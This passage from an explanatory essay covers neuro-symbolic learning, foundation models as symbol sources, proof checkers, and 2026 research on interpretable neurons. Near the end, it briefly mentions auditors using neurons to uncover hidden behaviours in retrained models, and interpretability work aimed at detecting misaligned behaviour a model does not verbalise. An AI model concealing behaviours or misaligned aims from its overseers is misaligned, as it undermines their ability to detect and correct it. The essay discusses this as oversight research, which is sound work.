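|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 °C | 20.0 °C | 23.8 °C |
| 1.4 | 20 °C | 21.2 °C | 24.8 °C |
| 2.0 | 30 °C | 30.0 °C | 26.2 °C |

At γ = 1, the controller never gets very close to either temperature in the rule. At γ = 20, it nearly follows the rule, but when the price is 1.0, the gradient for the threshold is about 260 times smaller than at γ = 1, so that case contributes almost nothing to training.

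Graf and Emami's soft decision trees chain several such choices, and each choice can depend on a weighted combination of all the inputs. Trees that started from handwritten rules generally stayed close enough to them to be rounded back into rules, but trees that started from random weights did not. The handwritten rules performed better overall than the soft trees or an ordinary deep network, although they did badly in cool months, probably because they switched on the cooling when nobody needed it.

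The trade-off was much weaker for Logical Neural Networks, whose weights almost always ended at 0 or 1. In one test, Graf and Emami started with a rule that turned on the air conditioning if it was hot and a second, meaningless condition held. Training reduced the second condition's weight to 0. The gate no longer computed the "and" in its template, but a reader could still see exactly what it computed. Graf and Emami also made the curves gradually steeper during training, so the rule was smooth at first and sharp at the end.

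These were tiny problems, and a clean rule was the best solution to each. Graf and Emami don't expect the result to carry over automatically to complex systems with noisy and incomplete data. A short rule may be less accurate where many weak pieces of evidence matter, as in some of the knowledge graphs on which DRUM beat its more readable variants.

### Foundation models as a source of symbols

A foundation model is a large network that is trained on broad data and can be directed with written instructions. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting such models supply the symbols. In the driving example, instead of training a network on "stop" and "go" labels, an engineer would ask the model whether a picture shows a pedestrian or a red light and pass its answers to the stop rules.

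Stein and colleagues compared this approach with systems trained through their rules. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best system of each kind.

| Task | Better approach | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | Training | 11 points |
| Evaluating handwritten arithmetic | Training | 25 points |
| Working out kinship from short texts | Prompting | 39 points |
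| Identifying plants from a leaf | Training | 31 points |
| Answering questions about pictured objects | Prompting | 15 points |

Larger foundation models generally did better, and those tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The trained systems were also more fragile. Adding a little noise to the images lowered their accuracy on handwritten arithmetic by 21 points, compared with 6 points for prompting.

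Stein and colleagues then looked at questions that a trained system had answered correctly and a prompted one had not. The trained system's intermediate symbols were right in none of the kinship cases, 14% of the pictured-object cases and 16% of the leaf cases. Its lead on these questions therefore came mostly from wrong symbols that happened to produce the right answer. These figures don't show how often its symbols were right overall, because the sample included only questions the prompted system got wrong. People often couldn't tell which symbols were right for the leaves either, and they barely agreed about texture.

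In one kinship example, the prompted foundation model extracted the correct relations, but the program could not derive the answer from them. The trained system extracted the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son and got the answer right. The prompted system's failure is more useful to an engineer because correct facts without a conclusion suggest a missing rule. Training hid this gap by changing what a predicate referred to.

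Prompting removes the pressure that creates reasoning shortcuts, because no "stop" or "go" label changes the model's weights. The task therefore can't teach the model to swap pedestrians and red lights. The predicates get their reference from how people used the words in the model's original training data. In the renaming test, replacing red_light with g08 in the rules is still harmless, but asking the model whether a picture shows a g08 would now be useless.

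The drawback is that the symbols now come from a very large model whose training data the engineer usually can't inspect. Stein and colleagues themselves describe foundation models as "fundamentally black-box". Marra and colleagues warn that systems which use pretrained models to name concepts may inherit those models' semantic mismatches. If a provider replaces the model with a new version, what red_light refers to may change even though the rules and the prompt stay the same. Engineers therefore still need labelled test images. They also still have to choose the predicates and write the rules, and Stein and colleagues consider automating those choices the main remaining problem.

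### Proof checkers outside the weights

Frontier models also use symbols when they call a proof checker. Marra and colleagues mention AlphaProof and systems that connect language models to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The neural network proposes a proof, and a separate program checks every step.

The symbols here lie outside the trained weights. Lean's definition of a prime number is text that people wrote, and training can't change it, even if the checker's results provide the training signal. A badly trained model may fail to find proofs, but a correct checker won't accept an invalid one. DeepProbLog's rules are also fixed, but they depend on learned predicates, which a mathematical proof in Lean doesn't need.

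The guarantee covers only the proof, not how the model found it or the model's other answers. It also depends on the theorem being stated correctly. If someone accidentally includes an assumption that no number satisfies, the theorem is vacuously true, and the checker will accept a proof of it. For a self-driving car, even writing the statement is an obstacle, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

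### Neurons that people can name

People who argue for explicit symbols usually assume that the units of an ordinary network have no clear meaning. In their July review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) still describe the standard view that networks represent many concepts in a limited number of dimensions, so a single neuron may respond to several that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore often train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into more readable features.

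Findings from 2026 challenge this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so researchers can trace a model's behaviour directly to neurons. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

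Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that extend an existing function to a related one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single function.

Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire followed this with more direct tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions. The simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage.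 They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron adds "John" for two kinds of prompt that have little in common, those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and those about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

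Wentworth's example of successful interpretation was a neuron that responds reliably to trees. If these estimates are right, researchers can now find many such neurons. But according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily conflict, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

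The number of neurons needed also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token, or piece of text, to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. The table shows the results for the four families without specialised subnetworks.

| Family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
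| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to account for one token, but the total number still rises. In the largest Gemma model, a full account would involve 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect description. This supports Byrnes's point that a system isn't necessarily readable just because its parts are.

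### What neurons and rules each leave out

A rule specifies how its predicates combine, but descriptions of neurons don't specify how the neurons combine, and the connections between them can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies strong connections that are irrelevant or even harmful to a model's behaviour. For example, a strong connection might link a unit that responds to red lights with one that responds to tomatoes, although the two are never active together. Someone who reads the weights might conclude that tomatoes affect how the car treats red lights. By contrast, a predicate that appears in no rule for stopping has no effect on the stop program's decision.

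Rules can also support guarantees for every input. The faithful rules that Wang and colleagues extracted from MMDRUM match the model on every possible database, whereas a description of a neuron is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the neuron results depend on the texts researchers used, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Descriptions of learned predicates are also only as reliable as their tests.

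On the other hand, people describe neurons after seeing what they do, so there is no designer's name to suggest a meaning the neuron may not have. Neurons can also reveal concepts for which nobody wrote a predicate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

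Researchers can find such behaviours without a complete account of the network. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding networks to research that can help with safety soon, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

The two approaches can be combined, because the part of a neural-symbolic system that computes red_light is an ordinary network. If engineers found that neurons for coats and faces were raising the red_light output, they would have evidence of a shortcut that they couldn't find by reading the rules. They could then see which decisions the shortcut could affect by checking where the rules use red_light.
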